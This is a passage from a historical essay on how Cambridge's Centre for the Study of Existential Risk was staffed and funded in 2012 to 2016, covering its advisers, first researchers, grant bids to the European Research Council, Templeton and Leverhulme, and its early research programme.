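Ó hÉigeartaigh had brought this division of labour from Oxford. In a call with Beckstead, he explained that one of his main goals at FHI was to relieve Bostrom of management and meetings with funders. Beckstead's notes of the call, *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (2014), are the best evidence of how CSER worked before it had researchers. Beckstead was also a research fellow at FHI and warned that he might have asked easy questions, but most of what he recorded is plain fact.

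Price was taking the lead among the three founders, although The Independent's *World's biggest brains get together to work out how to save us* had credited Rees with that role. Ó hÉigeartaigh was increasing his time on CSER from a day and a half a week to four days, and was moving to Cambridge to do so. An administrator at CRASSH also spent a small part of the week on CSER. FHI, by comparison, had nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator.

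The seed money paid for travel, the website, workshops and some of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. It also paid for a little administrative support at Cambridge, so CSER may have been paying for the CRASSH administrator. If so, the host contributed even less to the staff than it appears to have.

Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that his first priority was to raise enough money to start research, and his second was to widen CSER's network and add influential people to its board. A small donation would let him hire an assistant and complete the funding for one postdoctoral researcher, but he thought a single researcher would be a rather unexciting test of the project. With £1.5 million to £2 million, he would hire a full-time director, four researchers and a half-time administrator for three years. About £5 million would let him hire eight or nine researchers. He expected a director to be hard to find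 and thought Price could probably do the job for the first three years.

CSER ended up with something close to the middle plan, but with two directors. According to CSER's *New positions and recent hires*, by the autumn of 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh had left FHI to become full-time executive director. Price was academic director, funded for half his time, and remained a professor in the Faculty of Philosophy. Because CSER did not have to recruit a director from outside at that stage, the two people who had been running it informally chose its first researchers.

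Unpaid helpers did some of the centre's work. They may have included volunteers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though nobody seems to have recorded how many came or what they did. In 2015 a casual helper named Ryan answered applicants' questions on LessWrong. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* thanks members of the effective altruism community in Cambridge and elsewhere in Britain for volunteering.

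### The advisers

Beckstead asked whether the well-known people who had lent CSER their names might drift away if nothing happened. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that it was important to get going, but said they knew it would take time. A December 2012 list of advisers, which survives in a copy on an unrelated blog, has 13 people in Cambridge and 10 elsewhere. The table sorts them by the posts they held.

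| Field | In Cambridge | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | Tim Crane, Jane Heal | Nick Bostrom, David Chalmers |
| Economics, law and policy | Partha Dasgupta, Susan Owens, David Cleevely, Robert Doubleday | Doyne Farmer, Jonathan Wiener |
| Computing and cognitive science | Sean Holden | Margaret Boden, Dana Scott, Murray Shanahan |
| Physics, mathematics and statistics | Stephen Hawking, Adrian Kent, David Spiegelhalter | Max Tegmark |
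| Biology | William Sutherland | George Church, Robert May |
| Business and administration | Hermann Hauser, Adrian Weller | |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Scott, for example, was an emeritus professor of philosophy as well as of computer science. But however the 23 are sorted, philosophy is the only humanities subject with more than a token presence. The list includes no historian or literary scholar, and nobody with a post at CRASSH. All 23 had joined about eight months before CRASSH became the host, so the list is evidence of what the founders wanted rather than of the host's influence.

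The copied list of September 2013 has only seven Cambridge names. It seems more likely that the list is incomplete than that several people had left, since the South China Morning Post counted 26 supporters early in 2014, and several of the missing advisers would otherwise have had to leave and come back.

Price told Hebden that the founders had chosen extremely well-respected people to counter any impression of flakiness. Hawking was the most useful for that purpose. Vice's *Stephen Hawking versus the Robot Apocalypse* reported his arrival on his seventy-first birthday, in January 2013, and called the people behind the project "full time doomsday worriers", although none of them was working on it full time.

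The board kept growing after CRASSH became the host. Stuart Russell was a member by May 2014, according to Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy (2014). CSER's *Advisory board additions* welcomed him together with the philosopher Peter Singer, and said that Russell, co-author of the leading textbook on AI, would guide its researchers' work on safe AI. The founders were still recruiting eminent people wherever they could find them, and CSER's place in a humanities centre did not prevent a computer scientist in California from advising it.

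Some advisers did little more than let CSER use their names. Others gave talks, and CRASSH has recordings of Shanahan, Boden and Heal from 2015 and of Farmer and Wiener from 2017. A few did the work of senior staff. When CSER advertised for its first researchers in March 2015 (CSER 2015), it had three subprojects ready to start. Dasgupta would supervise work on ethics, Sutherland work on horizon scanning (structured methods for collecting and ranking early signs of future threats), and Doubleday work on responsible innovation. CSER had no senior academics apart from its founders, so its advisers largely determined which fields it could supervise research in.

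Dasgupta had the largest role. He is an economist who works on sustainability and on what one generation owes to the next. He was one of four principal investigators (the academics formally responsible for a grant) on the joint application of January 2013, with Price, Rees and Bostrom. He later worked on population ethics with one of the centre's first researchers, and Ó hÉigeartaigh credits him and Sutherland with guiding CSER on the loss of species. The University of Cambridge calls him "Chair of CSER" in its submission to REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research, but does not say when he took that position.

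In the submission, the university also counts among CSER's achievements a workshop that Dasgupta co-organised at the Vatican in May 2014, after which he urged the Pope to talk about climate change in his speeches. CSER had no researchers at the time, and Dasgupta, an eminent economist, would very likely have done the same without CSER.

### The first researchers

CSER hired its first researchers in two rounds in 2015. In the spring it chose Shahar Avin, Yang Liu and Bonnie Wintle. In the autumn it recruited for four posts on Managing Extreme Technological Risk, a three-year project with funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. More researchers followed in 2016.

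Avin came from Google. According to CRASSH, he had a Cambridge doctorate in history and philosophy of science, on how to distribute public money among research projects. Liu had a doctorate in philosophy from Columbia and worked on logic and probability. Wintle had a doctorate from the School of BioSciences at Melbourne, according to the University of Cambridge, and she specialised in improving experts' judgement, especially about conservation.

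Catherine Rhodes became academic project manager, one of the four Templeton posts. Her background was in international relations, and CSER's *Catherine Rhodes* describes her as an expert on the international governance of biotechnology. The job combined research with administration, and involved coordinating the projects, presenting them to funders and policy makers, and helping to raise more money. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the role CSER's biggest bottleneck. Rhodes held it for three years before succeeding him as executive director in 2019.

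Simon Beard, now SJ Beard, is a philosopher, according to Foresight Institute's *SJ Beard*. Adrian Currie worked on the philosophy of science, Julius Weitzdörfer on law and disasters, and Tatsuya Amano on environmental catastrophes. The disciplines in the table for Weitzdörfer and Amano are inferred from the subjects CSER hired them to study.

| Researcher | Started | Discipline | Group | Source of salary |
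|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | September 2015 | History and philosophy of science | Humanities | Unclear |
| Yang Liu | Autumn 2015 | Philosophy | Humanities | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
| Catherine Rhodes | January 2016 | International relations | Social sciences | Templeton, inferred from the advert |
| Bonnie Wintle | February 2016 | Biosciences | Natural sciences | Unclear |
| Simon Beard | April 2016 | Philosophy | Humanities | Templeton, inferred from the advert |
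| Adrian Currie | June 2016 | Philosophy of science | Humanities | Templeton, inferred from the advert |
| Julius Weitzdörfer | By August 2016 | Law | Social sciences | Unclear |
| Tatsuya Amano | September 2016 | Environmental science | Natural sciences | Unclear |

In total, four came from the humanities, two from the social sciences, two from the natural sciences and none from computing. All four in the humanities group are philosophers of some kind. Avin had worked as a software engineer, which might count as half a point for computing, but his research post didn't depend on that experience.

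Who paid the researchers is harder to establish than which disciplines they came from. The Templeton project supported Yang Liu's work, according to his CRASSH page, although CSER had hired him in the earlier round. His page at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists later support from the Leverhulme Trust and the Isaac Newton Trust. The Templeton project seems to have supported Rhodes, Beard and Currie too, but this is an inference from how closely their work matches the posts CSER advertised for it. The project also supported Price, according to his Berggruen Institute biography.

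CSER was much better at finding money for researchers than for people to run the centre. In the summer of 2016, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that most of its grants did not allow it to hire managers, fundraisers or administrators, so it was "heavily ops-constrained". He hoped to recruit another project manager and was about to interview for an administrator. CRASSH was supposed to provide logistical support, but it had evidently not filled this gap.

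### Host, grants or Oxford

Four of the first eight researchers were philosophers. CRASSH might have influenced this by deterring scientists from applying. When Ó hÉigeartaigh announced CSER's first jobs on LessWrong in March 2015, one potential applicant noticed that the three supervisors were an economist, a conservation biologist and someone with a doctorate in geography, all under an arts and humanities centre. This person couldn't tell how much of the work was science, or who would supervise somebody from a field that CSER lacked.

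In *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, Ó hÉigeartaigh posted a reply from Price, who said that CSER didn't want to list every relevant field because applicants might think of ones it had missed. Price expected the researchers to publish mainly in their own fields' journals and to continue their careers in those fields, which would spread interest in extreme risks among their colleagues. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that CSER would arrange outside supervision where necessary, so a computer scientist, for example, might divide the week between CSER and a technical group. The reader found the positions much more attractive after these replies, so CSER's location in a humanities centre can't have been a decisive obstacle, at least for someone who asked.

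He also described an earlier candidate who had wanted to study the extreme risks of cooling the planet with sulphate particles, and the politics of doing so. CSER had people who could supervise the politics but not the climate modelling, so it arranged for a specialist in Germany to help. The funder turned the proposal down. CSER's expertise came from its founders and advisers rather than from the humanities centre that housed it, so it would have had the same gap in almost any building that didn't contain climate scientists.

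The terms of the grants explain the second round of hiring much better than CRASSH's role as host does. The autumn adverts listed the relevant disciplines: philosophy and economics for one post, philosophy of science and the social study of science for another, and a mixture of social sciences, philosophy of science and technical fields for a third. CSER would consider people from other fields, but a post on population ethics and the limits of cost-benefit analysis was likely to go to a philosopher or an economist, and Beard got it. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2016 that CSER's first grants had "a heavy philosophy and social science component", which he put down partly to its early "reputational resources, leadership, and opportunities". He didn't mention CRASSH, though being based at a humanities centre could have helped create those opportunities.

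Grant terms explain the first round less well. That spring CSER had some money with few conditions attached, and it invited candidates to propose their own projects. Wintle fitted the horizon-scanning project that Sutherland was to supervise. Avin and Liu, both philosophers, did not obviously fit any of the three ready-made projects, so they probably came in through the open part of the competition. CSER had the most freedom in this part of the recruitment and still hired no scientists there, though two people are a very small sample.

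Where CSER looked for candidates may have affected who applied. *Postdoctoral researcher*, CSER's advert on a philosophy jobs board, particularly invited philosophers to apply for the post with Dasgupta. It directed applicants to CRASSH's website only to submit their forms. *One week left for CSER researcher applications*, a reminder from Sean OH and Ryan, named seven disciplines, from economics to conservation studies, but not computing. Yet Ó hÉigeartaigh had put computer science and mathematics first when he listed the obviously relevant fields on LessWrong.

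Liu worked with Price on decision theory, Currie with Price on the culture of science, Beard with Dasgupta on population ethics, and Wintle with Sutherland on horizon scanning. Each senior partner was a founder or an adviser who had joined before CRASSH did. CSER's 2016 update lists ten Cambridge groups and departments it was working with, including machine learning, synthetic biology, international law and philosophy, but none of CRASSH's other projects. If CRASSH had shaped the recruitment through its own scholars, at least one of them would probably appear in these arrangements.

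Oxford had a large influence on the centre's management but little on its choice of researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh came from FHI, which also provided a model for running such a centre and helped with the first applications. The biographies of the eight researchers do not suggest that any of them had held a post at FHI, although soon after starting, Avin was due to visit to settle what he would work on. Ó hÉigeartaigh had noticed at FHI and CSER that much of the best work came from people whose backgrounds had not seemed relevant to him, including cosmologists, philosophers and neuroscientists. That experience would have made him more willing to hire a logician to work on AI.

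In his announcement, he wrote that some disciplines had heard less than others about existential risk because of a "founder effect", a term from genetics for how a population started by a few individuals inherits whatever genes those few happened to have. The study of existential risk had started with a small group in which philosophers were prominent, so philosophers were more likely than most scholars to know about the jobs and want them. A centre in the Computer Laboratory that advertised on the same websites would have had many of the same applicants.

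CSER's plans for 2016 suggest that it had no one from computing because it lacked the money to hire them, although this gap looks more like the influence of a humanities host than anything else in the record. By then CSER had helped to create the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a separate Cambridge centre for research on AI. CFI was due to start recruiting five researchers in late autumn, and technical AI safety was first on the list of subjects. CSER's own grant money was already committed, but the people who had hired its four philosophers were ready to look for computer scientists once they had a grant to pay for them.

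## The funding bids and who paid

CSER's founders announced the centre in November 2012 without the money to run it. Over the next three years they and Ó hÉigeartaigh applied to a European research council, a British one and at least two charitable foundations, and relied on donations in the meantime. Both research councils turned them down, but in 2015 the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for CSER's first large project and the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million for CFI.

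### Seed money

Ó hÉigeartaigh gave Beckstead the most detailed account of CSER's early finances in April 2014. Tallinn had given £60,000 in seed funding, and CSER had spent some of it. A further £24,000 had allowed Ó hÉigeartaigh to work longer hours and move to Cambridge. CSER also had a pledge of £50,000 a year, which it expected to receive for three years. The notes don't include the source of the £24,000 or the pledge.

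These were small amounts. FHI estimated that a researcher in Oxford cost about £55,000 a year in salary, insurance, office rent and bare essentials, or £77,000 with travel, workshops and a share of other people's time. Tallinn's gift would have paid for one such researcher for about a year. FHI was spending about £700,000 a year, and more than 80 per cent of its money came from industry and academic funders. CSER wanted to add another £20,000 a year to the promised £50,000 before it hired a postdoctoral researcher, roughly in line with FHI's estimates.

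A foundation that usually paid half the cost of a project had expressed interest in CSER, and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that seed money and donations would cover the other half for the first year. He thought this might be the quickest way to launch the centre fully.

One reader on LessWrong found it strange that the founders were looking for grants when they could pay for some of the work themselves. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that they were already giving money and time. Price and Rees weren't rich enough to fund a research centre, and Tallinn was also supporting FHI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and other organisations. He added that a centre with outside money, particularly from "respected academic funding bodies", probably looks more reputable than one funded mainly by its own organisers.

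This explanation applies the respectability motive to funding, and it comes from the person who was writing the applications. He could be expected to give it whether or not it was the main reason, since the founders could not have paid for the centre they wanted. But the first application did go to about as respectable a funder as they could have found.

### The European application

The first bid was titled "A New Science of Existential Risk", according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. CSER and FHI sent it to the European Research Council, the European Union's funding body for basic research, in January 2013. It proposed a five-year programme under Price, Rees, Bostrom and Dasgupta. By August it had passed two rounds of judging, and the applicants expected a final decision at the end of the year, but the council then turned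 it down.

Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't say which of the council's schemes CSER had applied to, but it was almost certainly the Synergy Grants. The European Research Council's *€1.75 billion for new ERC research projects* (2012) lists the deadlines for all its 2013 competitions, and only the Synergy competition closed in January, on the 10th. Synergy bids also required two to four principal investigators (University of Cambridge, 2015), and CSER's had four, while the council's other large grants went to individuals. The European Commission (2013) announced the Synergy winners on 18 December, which matches the decision date Ó hÉigeartaigh expected.

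The Synergy Grants were very hard to win. The European Research Council's *Annual Report on the ERC activities and achievements in 2013* (2014) records 449 applications, of which the council evaluated 427 and funded 13, a success rate of 3.0 per cent. The year before, it had funded 11 out of 697. Nine of the 13 winners in 2013 had applied unsuccessfully in 2012, which left four grants for first-time applicants. CSER must have been a first-time applicant, because the 2012 competition closed in January of that year, before the three founders had launched a website. The scheme was a two-year pilot and this was its second year, so CSER had no obvious next round to enter.

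A refusal at these odds tells us very little. Suppose we begin undecided between two views of the council. On the first, it would never have funded research on existential risk. On the second, it gave CSER the same 3 per cent chance as everyone else. A refusal is certain on the first view and 97 per cent likely on the second, so the probability of the first view after a refusal is

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 0.508

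The refusal should raise our estimate from 50 per cent to just under 51. A team with an average chance would have to submit 23 such applications to be more likely than not to win at least one.

CSER's bid did better than the average one, however, so its final refusal is slightly stronger evidence that the council was closed to the subject. The annual report doesn't say how many bids reached the final stage, but if one in four of them won, the same calculation puts the probability that the council was closed at about 57 per cent. The bid's earlier success also counts, because the council had two chances to reject it before the final stage and didn't. If a council that would never fund the subject was only half as likely as a fair one to let the bid get that far, the probability falls to 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that the bid's history as a whole may be slightly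 encouraging.

### Too much money, or the wrong subject

Ó hÉigeartaigh told LessWrong's readers that reviewers had ranked the proposal very highly but that its chances had never been good. He explained that the applicants wanted a large sum and that their subject was not "traditional" in universities.

CSER and FHI were probably asking for less than the average winner of this competition got, though it was a lot of money for philosophers. The winners received an average of €11.5 million each, with a maximum of €15 million. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that CSER would need about £5 million to do the work in the application. Even with the roughly £3 million that he thought would let FHI set up a joint programme of this kind, among other things, the total is less than €10 million.

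The second half of his explanation is harder to assess. The council created the scheme for research that crossed disciplines, but it divided the first round of judging by discipline. According to the European Research Council's *ERC Synergy Grant Panel 2013*, there were two panels for the physical sciences and engineering, two for the life sciences, and one for the social sciences and humanities. A new panel, made up of the five chairs, a chair of its own and sixteen others, then made the final decision. CSER's application probably went first to the social sciences and humanities panel, since three of its four leaders were philosophers or economists. An unfamiliar subject would probably have hurt the bid most in that first round, where specialists compared it with work in their own fields. But the bid seems to have failed later, before a panel whose members all had to judge subjects they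 didn't know.

That panel was also willing to fund the humanities. Its choices included a project on religion, language and the state, led from the British Museum, the British Library and London's School of Oriental and African Studies, and another on how people develop social minds. These were two of the thirteen projects it chose, or about 15 per cent, which is close to the 17 per cent of its 2013 budget that the council had set aside for the social sciences and humanities. But these projects had established institutions behind them, while CSER had no staff, had published nothing, and was asking for enough to hire eight or nine researchers. A cautious panel might have objected to that in any discipline.

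Less than two years after refusing the joint bid, the council funded Bostrom, one of the bid's four leaders, to study some of the same dangers. In August 2015 it awarded him €2 million to find a better guide than the precautionary principle to decisions about speculative but possibly catastrophic threats, as the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) reports. The project's abstract, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, gives geoengineering, biotechnology and machine intelligence as examples of technologies that might have catastrophic consequences.

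Bostrom had applied for an Advanced Grant, which is for established individual researchers. In 2013, 12.2 per cent of applications for these grants succeeded, four times the rate for Synergy Grants, though the average award was smaller. His project also drew on decision theory, a subject that reviewers would recognise. His success shows that existential risk research could win funding in Brussels, but it is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that a whole new field was a lot to ask for at once.

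### A second refusal, then a foundation

In the autumn of 2013 CSER applied to the Arts and Humanities Research Council, which publicly funds humanities research in Britain. This was the first application on record after CRASSH became the host. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported "the same result", meaning that reviewers had ranked the proposal highly but the council had not funded it. He didn't give the subject, the scheme or the sum. He hoped to reuse the material in later applications and had already turned to foundations, several of which he thought might like the sort of programme the European council had rejected.

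Foundations had a practical advantage too. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that Oxford had to charge research councils the "full economic" cost of researchers on their grants, including a share of what the university spends on buildings and services. Oxford could usually waive this for posts funded by philanthropists, so the same researcher cost them considerably less. If Cambridge had similar rules, CSER could do more with a pound from a foundation than with one from a research council.

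By April 2014 he was preparing an application to "a major foundation" for £1.5 million. He planned to submit it in late May and expected an answer in November. He said funding on that scale would pay for a "pilot phase", after which it should be easier to raise more.

The notes don't name the foundation, but it may well have been the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Its *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* records a grant to CSER of $2,744,668, then worth about £1.8 million, for three years from October 2015, with Price as project director. The sum is about right, and Templeton later called the work a "pilot project" when it funded a successor. But the grant began almost a year after CSER had expected its answer, so it could have come from another application.

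Whichever application it came from, the Templeton project had a lot in common with the European bid. Price and Rees still headed CSER, and Ó hÉigeartaigh told the Templeton World Charity Foundation in his interview that Dasgupta and Bostrom were both advisers on the new project, so all four leaders of the failed bid were involved again. The successor project, under Rees, was called "A Science of Global Risk", which is close to the title that the European council had turned down. A different funder seems to have paid for CSER's original programme in instalments.

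The grant paid for much of the first research team. Its description presents CSER in scientific terms, as a centre meant "to lead the international scientific community" in work on these risks. The foundation filed the award under "Other Charitable Purposes", so the applicants evidently didn't need to fit a science or humanities heading.

### The Leverhulme award

The Leverhulme Trust is a British charity that funds research in almost any subject. On 10 December 2014 it announced a competition for new research centres, each of which could receive up to £10 million over ten years. Each university could make only one bid as the lead applicant. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blog post by someone who had to manage the competition inside a British university, describes the writer's dismay at this rule, which meant choosing among colleagues and being scrupulously fair about it.

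Cambridge must have made a similar choice, and it used its one bid to propose a centre on AI. Research Professional News reported that the trust set no themes for a later, very similar round. If that was also true of the first round, the applicants chose AI themselves.

The University of Cambridge (2015) announced in December that the bid had won £10 million to set up CFI. The Leverhulme Trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", which suited a proposal about machines more intelligent than people. Price would direct the centre, and Zoubin Ghahramani, Cambridge's professor of information engineering, would be his deputy. The partners were the Oxford Martin School, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. CFI was one of four centres that the trust funded, but the number of applicants, and so the success rate, doesn't seem to be public. The trust awarded about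 £110 million that year, about an eleventh of it to CFI.

CSER and CRASSH both had a leading part in the proposal. The university said the applicants had developed it with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who described the new centre as building on CSER's work on high-level AI and putting it in a broader context. Price said a proposal combining four universities and many disciplines "could not have been achieved without CRASSH's vision and expertise". *Pioneering intelligent futures*, from Trinity College, Cambridge, credits both centres with "pivotal roles".

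This is the best evidence that CRASSH helped anyone connected with CSER to raise money. It should be discounted somewhat, because people tend to praise their partners when they announce a large grant. Trinity was Price's own college, and its article shares several quotations with the university's, so it probably isn't an independent source. Neither article explains what CRASSH did. Still, Price specifically thanked CRASSH for its help with the proposal. A centre with long experience of running projects across faculties could plausibly have helped with a bid involving four universities. It may have helped even more in the contest inside Cambridge, where this proposal had to beat other proposals from the university.

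### Currie on how science rewards research

By the end of 2015, two research councils had turned down CSER's bids and two foundations had funded it. Adrian Currie, one of the philosophers CSER hired in 2016, developed an argument that would help explain this pattern, although he wasn't writing about these bids.

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie argues that a successful science of existential risk will have to be creative. Existential risks, especially those from new technologies, are complex and unprecedented, so researchers can't simply count past cases or apply a settled method. He offers an account of creativity that applies to whole scientific communities, and argues that science as now organised doesn't reward it. Scientists are encouraged to compete with one another and to keep publishing, which favours conservative work. Currie accepts that conservative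 rules may suit other subjects, but thinks they are badly adapted to this one. He wants research on existential risk to draw on many disciplines, tolerate several approaches at once and take opportunities as they arise, with incentives to match.

Some of CSER's experience is consistent with the view that research funding favours established fields. The European Research Council says that it judges proposals on "the sole criterion of scientific excellence", and reviewers usually take their idea of excellence from existing fields. Being able to apply twice also helped, as most of the successful Synergy applicants had. That favours established groups over a new centre with one part-time manager. The official assessment of British research also sorts work by discipline. In 2021 the University of Cambridge submitted CSER's work under philosophy, and credited the research of CSER's philosophers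 with making all of the claimed achievements possible.

But CSER's history also counts against Currie's argument, because there was clearly some money for unusual research, and for research on why there isn't more of it. Within three years of its announcement, a centre with almost no publications had helped to win one of the country's largest awards for research on AI's future, from a trust that had asked for disruptive ideas. The European council had funded Bostrom. Currie was about to study creativity across the sciences with the philosopher Marta Halina, on a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, according to CRASSH's *Meet the researcher Adrian Currie*.

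Currie could reply that foundations are the exception, and that refusals from research councils are what he would predict. But research councils refuse nearly everybody, so CSER's two failures don't show that they penalise creative work. Showing that would require comparing unconventional proposals with conventional ones of similar quality. There is also the problem, which Price met with cold fusion, of how to relax standards without letting in nonsense.

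Even if science is too conservative, funders may not be mainly responsible. O'Connor (2019), a philosopher of science, lists the causes usually blamed, including funding bodies, peer review and competition for jobs. She proposes a different cause, the way research groups form, produce work and dissolve. Scientists who do safe work can train students to continue it, so their groups multiply, whereas success in risky work is hard to repeat or teach. If she is right, better grants would solve only part of the problem Currie describes. A new field would also need posts that last long enough for people to train successors, and CSER's main grant lasted three years.

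### What the host contributed

The table lists the funding in order. The last column shows whether CRASSH was already the host when CSER or its partners applied for or received the money.

| Date | Funder | Purpose | Sum | Outcome | CRASSH already host? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | European Research Council, almost certainly a Synergy Grant | "A New Science of Existential Risk", five years | Not public; about £5 million for CSER's work | Refused at a late stage, probably in December 2013 | No |
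| By August 2013 | Jaan Tallinn | Setting up CSER | £60,000 | Received | Announced at the same time |
| Autumn 2013 | Arts and Humanities Research Council | Not public | Not public | Ranked highly, refused | Yes |
| By April 2014 | Not named | More of the manager's time | £24,000 | Received | Yes |
| By April 2014 | Not named | Towards a postdoctoral researcher | £50,000 a year, expected for three years | Promised | Yes |
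| May 2014 (planned) | "A major foundation" | Pilot phase | £1.5 million | Unknown; possibly became the Templeton grant | Yes |
| October 2015 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | Managing Extreme Technological Risk, three years | $2,744,668 | Awarded | Yes |
| December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | CFI | £10 million | Awarded | Yes |

There is no record of CRASSH being involved in the European bid. CSER and FHI submitted it seven months before CRASSH became the host, and relied on the bid's four leaders and FHI's experience. CRASSH was therefore not responsible for how far the bid got or for its failure.

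The application to the Arts and Humanities Research Council did not depend on the new host, CRASSH. Price was a professor of philosophy and could have applied from his own faculty. FHI, which belonged to a philosophy faculty, had a small joint application of its own with the same council in the spring of 2014. CRASSH may still have made the bid easier to prepare, since a humanities centre would certainly have known how to approach that council.

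The same is probably true of the Templeton grant. The foundation's description of the project mentions the University of Cambridge, CSER and Price, but not CRASSH. CRASSH was available to administer the grant of nearly $3 million, but another Cambridge department would have been too. CFI is therefore the only award for which anyone has said that CRASSH was essential.

CSER's address affected how money reached it within Cambridge. In March 2018 the Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research at the university, agreed to give £668,145 over five years towards CSER's salaries. The trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) lists this as a grant to the School of Arts and Humanities, under Price's name. The trust usually requires departments to find matching money from outside, so CSER's earlier success with foundations may have helped. But Price's own faculty belongs to the same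 school, so the grant might have appeared under the same heading if CSER had been based there.

Nobody has reported a funder turning CSER down because it was in a humanities centre, but being in one may have made it harder to apply for some grants. There is no record of CSER applying in these years to the British research councils for engineering, biology or medicine, which had far more to spend than the one for the humanities. In a science department, CSER would have had colleagues who regularly applied to these councils and could have served as principal investigators. Two of its founders were not in a position to do this for AI or biotechnology, and Price was a philosopher. However, the Leverhulme bid suggests that CSER could have solved this problem, since the bid's leaders found a professor of engineering to be deputy director when they needed one.

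The order of the applications fits the respectability explanation rather well. CSER applied first to two research councils and then to foundations, and there is no sign that it passed over conventional money in favour of Tallinn's. It applied to a humanities funder only once, which gives the subject-matter explanation little support. It is harder to tell whether CSER wanted respectability or just needed the money, because research councils and large foundations were also the only obvious sources of several million pounds.

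CSER's later history suggests that financial need mattered a good deal. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* describes a $1 million grant to CSER and says the institute's support made it possible to recruit a director for five years from July 2023. Tallinn, one of CSER's founders, also co-founded the institute. Ten years after Ó hÉigeartaigh explained why outside money looked better, CSER still depended on an organisation close to a founder to pay for its director.

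## The first research programme

CSER had a list of dangers to study almost three years before it had researchers. In its November 2012 announcement, the University of Cambridge named biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI as areas where technology might pose "extinction-level" risks. These subjects have little science in common, and the announcement gave no method for studying them. Rees had already argued in his books that biotechnology was worth worrying about. The case for worrying about AI was less familiar and much easier to mock, and Price made it himself two months later.

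### Price's argument about AGI

The essay that Price wrote for the New York Times in January 2013 rests on three propositions:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are largely accidents of biology.
2. That intelligence nevertheless makes us who we are and accounts for our success as a species.
3. Technology is likely to let us get around the biological limits, either by altering our own minds or by building machines that can do as much.

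He concludes that intelligence will probably escape from biology at some point, and that we have no compelling reason to be confident we would come through the change in reasonable shape.

The first proposition removes a reason for thinking that human intelligence is near the maximum, and the second explains why that matters. Price compares human intelligence to Mount Fuji. We have lived on its summit for hundreds of generations and have never had to consider what would happen if the mountain changed shape or a taller one rose beside it. In the university's announcement he made the same point with gorillas, which are dying out because people, without being hostile to them, arrange the environment to suit themselves.

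The third proposition is the contested one. Some critics point to AI's history of disappointments, and others think minds differ fundamentally from computers. Price replies to both that biology has already produced intelligence, using material inside our skulls that scientists can examine, so it must be possible in principle to produce it artificially. A computer may never write philosophy, but people who worry about AI often worry about "dumb optimizers", machines with a simple goal, such as making furniture, that might make far more of it by taking over resources people need to survive.

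Price admits that the third proposition could fail in two ways. Evolution may have reached some fundamental limit despite its constraints, or working out how the brain produces intelligence may be beyond us for the foreseeable future. He offers no evidence against either possibility, but asks whether we would bet our grandchildren on one of them being true. This changes the question from how likely AGI is to how much caution the stakes justify, and weakens the proposition from "technology is likely to do this" to "we can't rule it out".

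Price needs only the weaker version to justify a research centre, because a chance of disaster worth taking seriously is enough if researchers can do something useful about it. Tallinn compares the precaution to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even when a crash is unlikely and though belts occasionally make things worse. The essay contains almost nothing about what the researchers would do.

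Some years later, in his interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he guessed that the existential risk this century was between nought and 10 per cent for AI, and the same for synthetic biology. He called both risks "certainly non negligible", although his range included nought, and stressed that he was relying on people who knew more than he did.

He also explained why AI worried him more. He expected synthetic biology to produce mostly useful results, with a small chance of catastrophe, but he expected AI to lead to either utopia or dystopia, with little in between. In 1965, I. J. Good had joked that an ultra-intelligent machine would be worth a "mega-Keynes". Someone had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion, and Good multiplied that by a million, but he was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. If Good was right to be unsure,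 researchers should put as much effort into reaching the good outcome as into avoiding the bad one.

### From dangers to methods

CSER's first programme had little to do with this argument. A CSER job advert from April 2015 divided the centre's agenda into two parts. The first was a general method for identifying, assessing and reducing extreme technological risks. The second was the analysis of particular risks, probably starting with AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering, virus research, systemic risks and the loss of biodiversity. The posts belonged mainly to the first part.

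Managing Extreme Technological Risk continued on the same lines. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the researchers would begin with a preliminary model of what studying and managing these risks requires, then improve it by trying out parts of it. CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* adds the hypothesis that studying the risks together in one centre with strong links to technologists and policy makers would uncover new insights. This hypothesis is hard to disprove, since any group of capable researchers will have some new insights. A fair test would compare the centre's researchers with similar people working in separate departments.

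Starting with general methods suited a new centre because the work needs no laboratory and can begin before anyone settles which danger is worst. CSER's people disagreed about that. Price chose AI, and Rees was most worried in the short term about misuse of biology and of computer networks. Rhodes, the academic project manager, thought a tipping point into extreme climate change was more probable than many other existential risks.

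According to the job adverts and Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, the project had five strands: horizon scanning, the evaluation of risks, the culture of science, decision theory for AI, and responsible innovation.

### A horizon scan, step by step

Horizon scanning is the search for new developments that people should prepare for before they become well known. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, by Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, is the project's best worked example. It followed a procedure that Sutherland and others published in 2011.

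1. **Collecting issues.** Twenty-seven participants from universities, industry, security and policy each sent in short summaries of two to five issues. To keep the issues equally specific, the organisers circulated an example framed at five levels. "Dual-use research", meaning research that can help or harm people, was too broad. A single symposium about a moratorium was too narrow. The changing regulation of experiments that make viruses more dangerous was about right.
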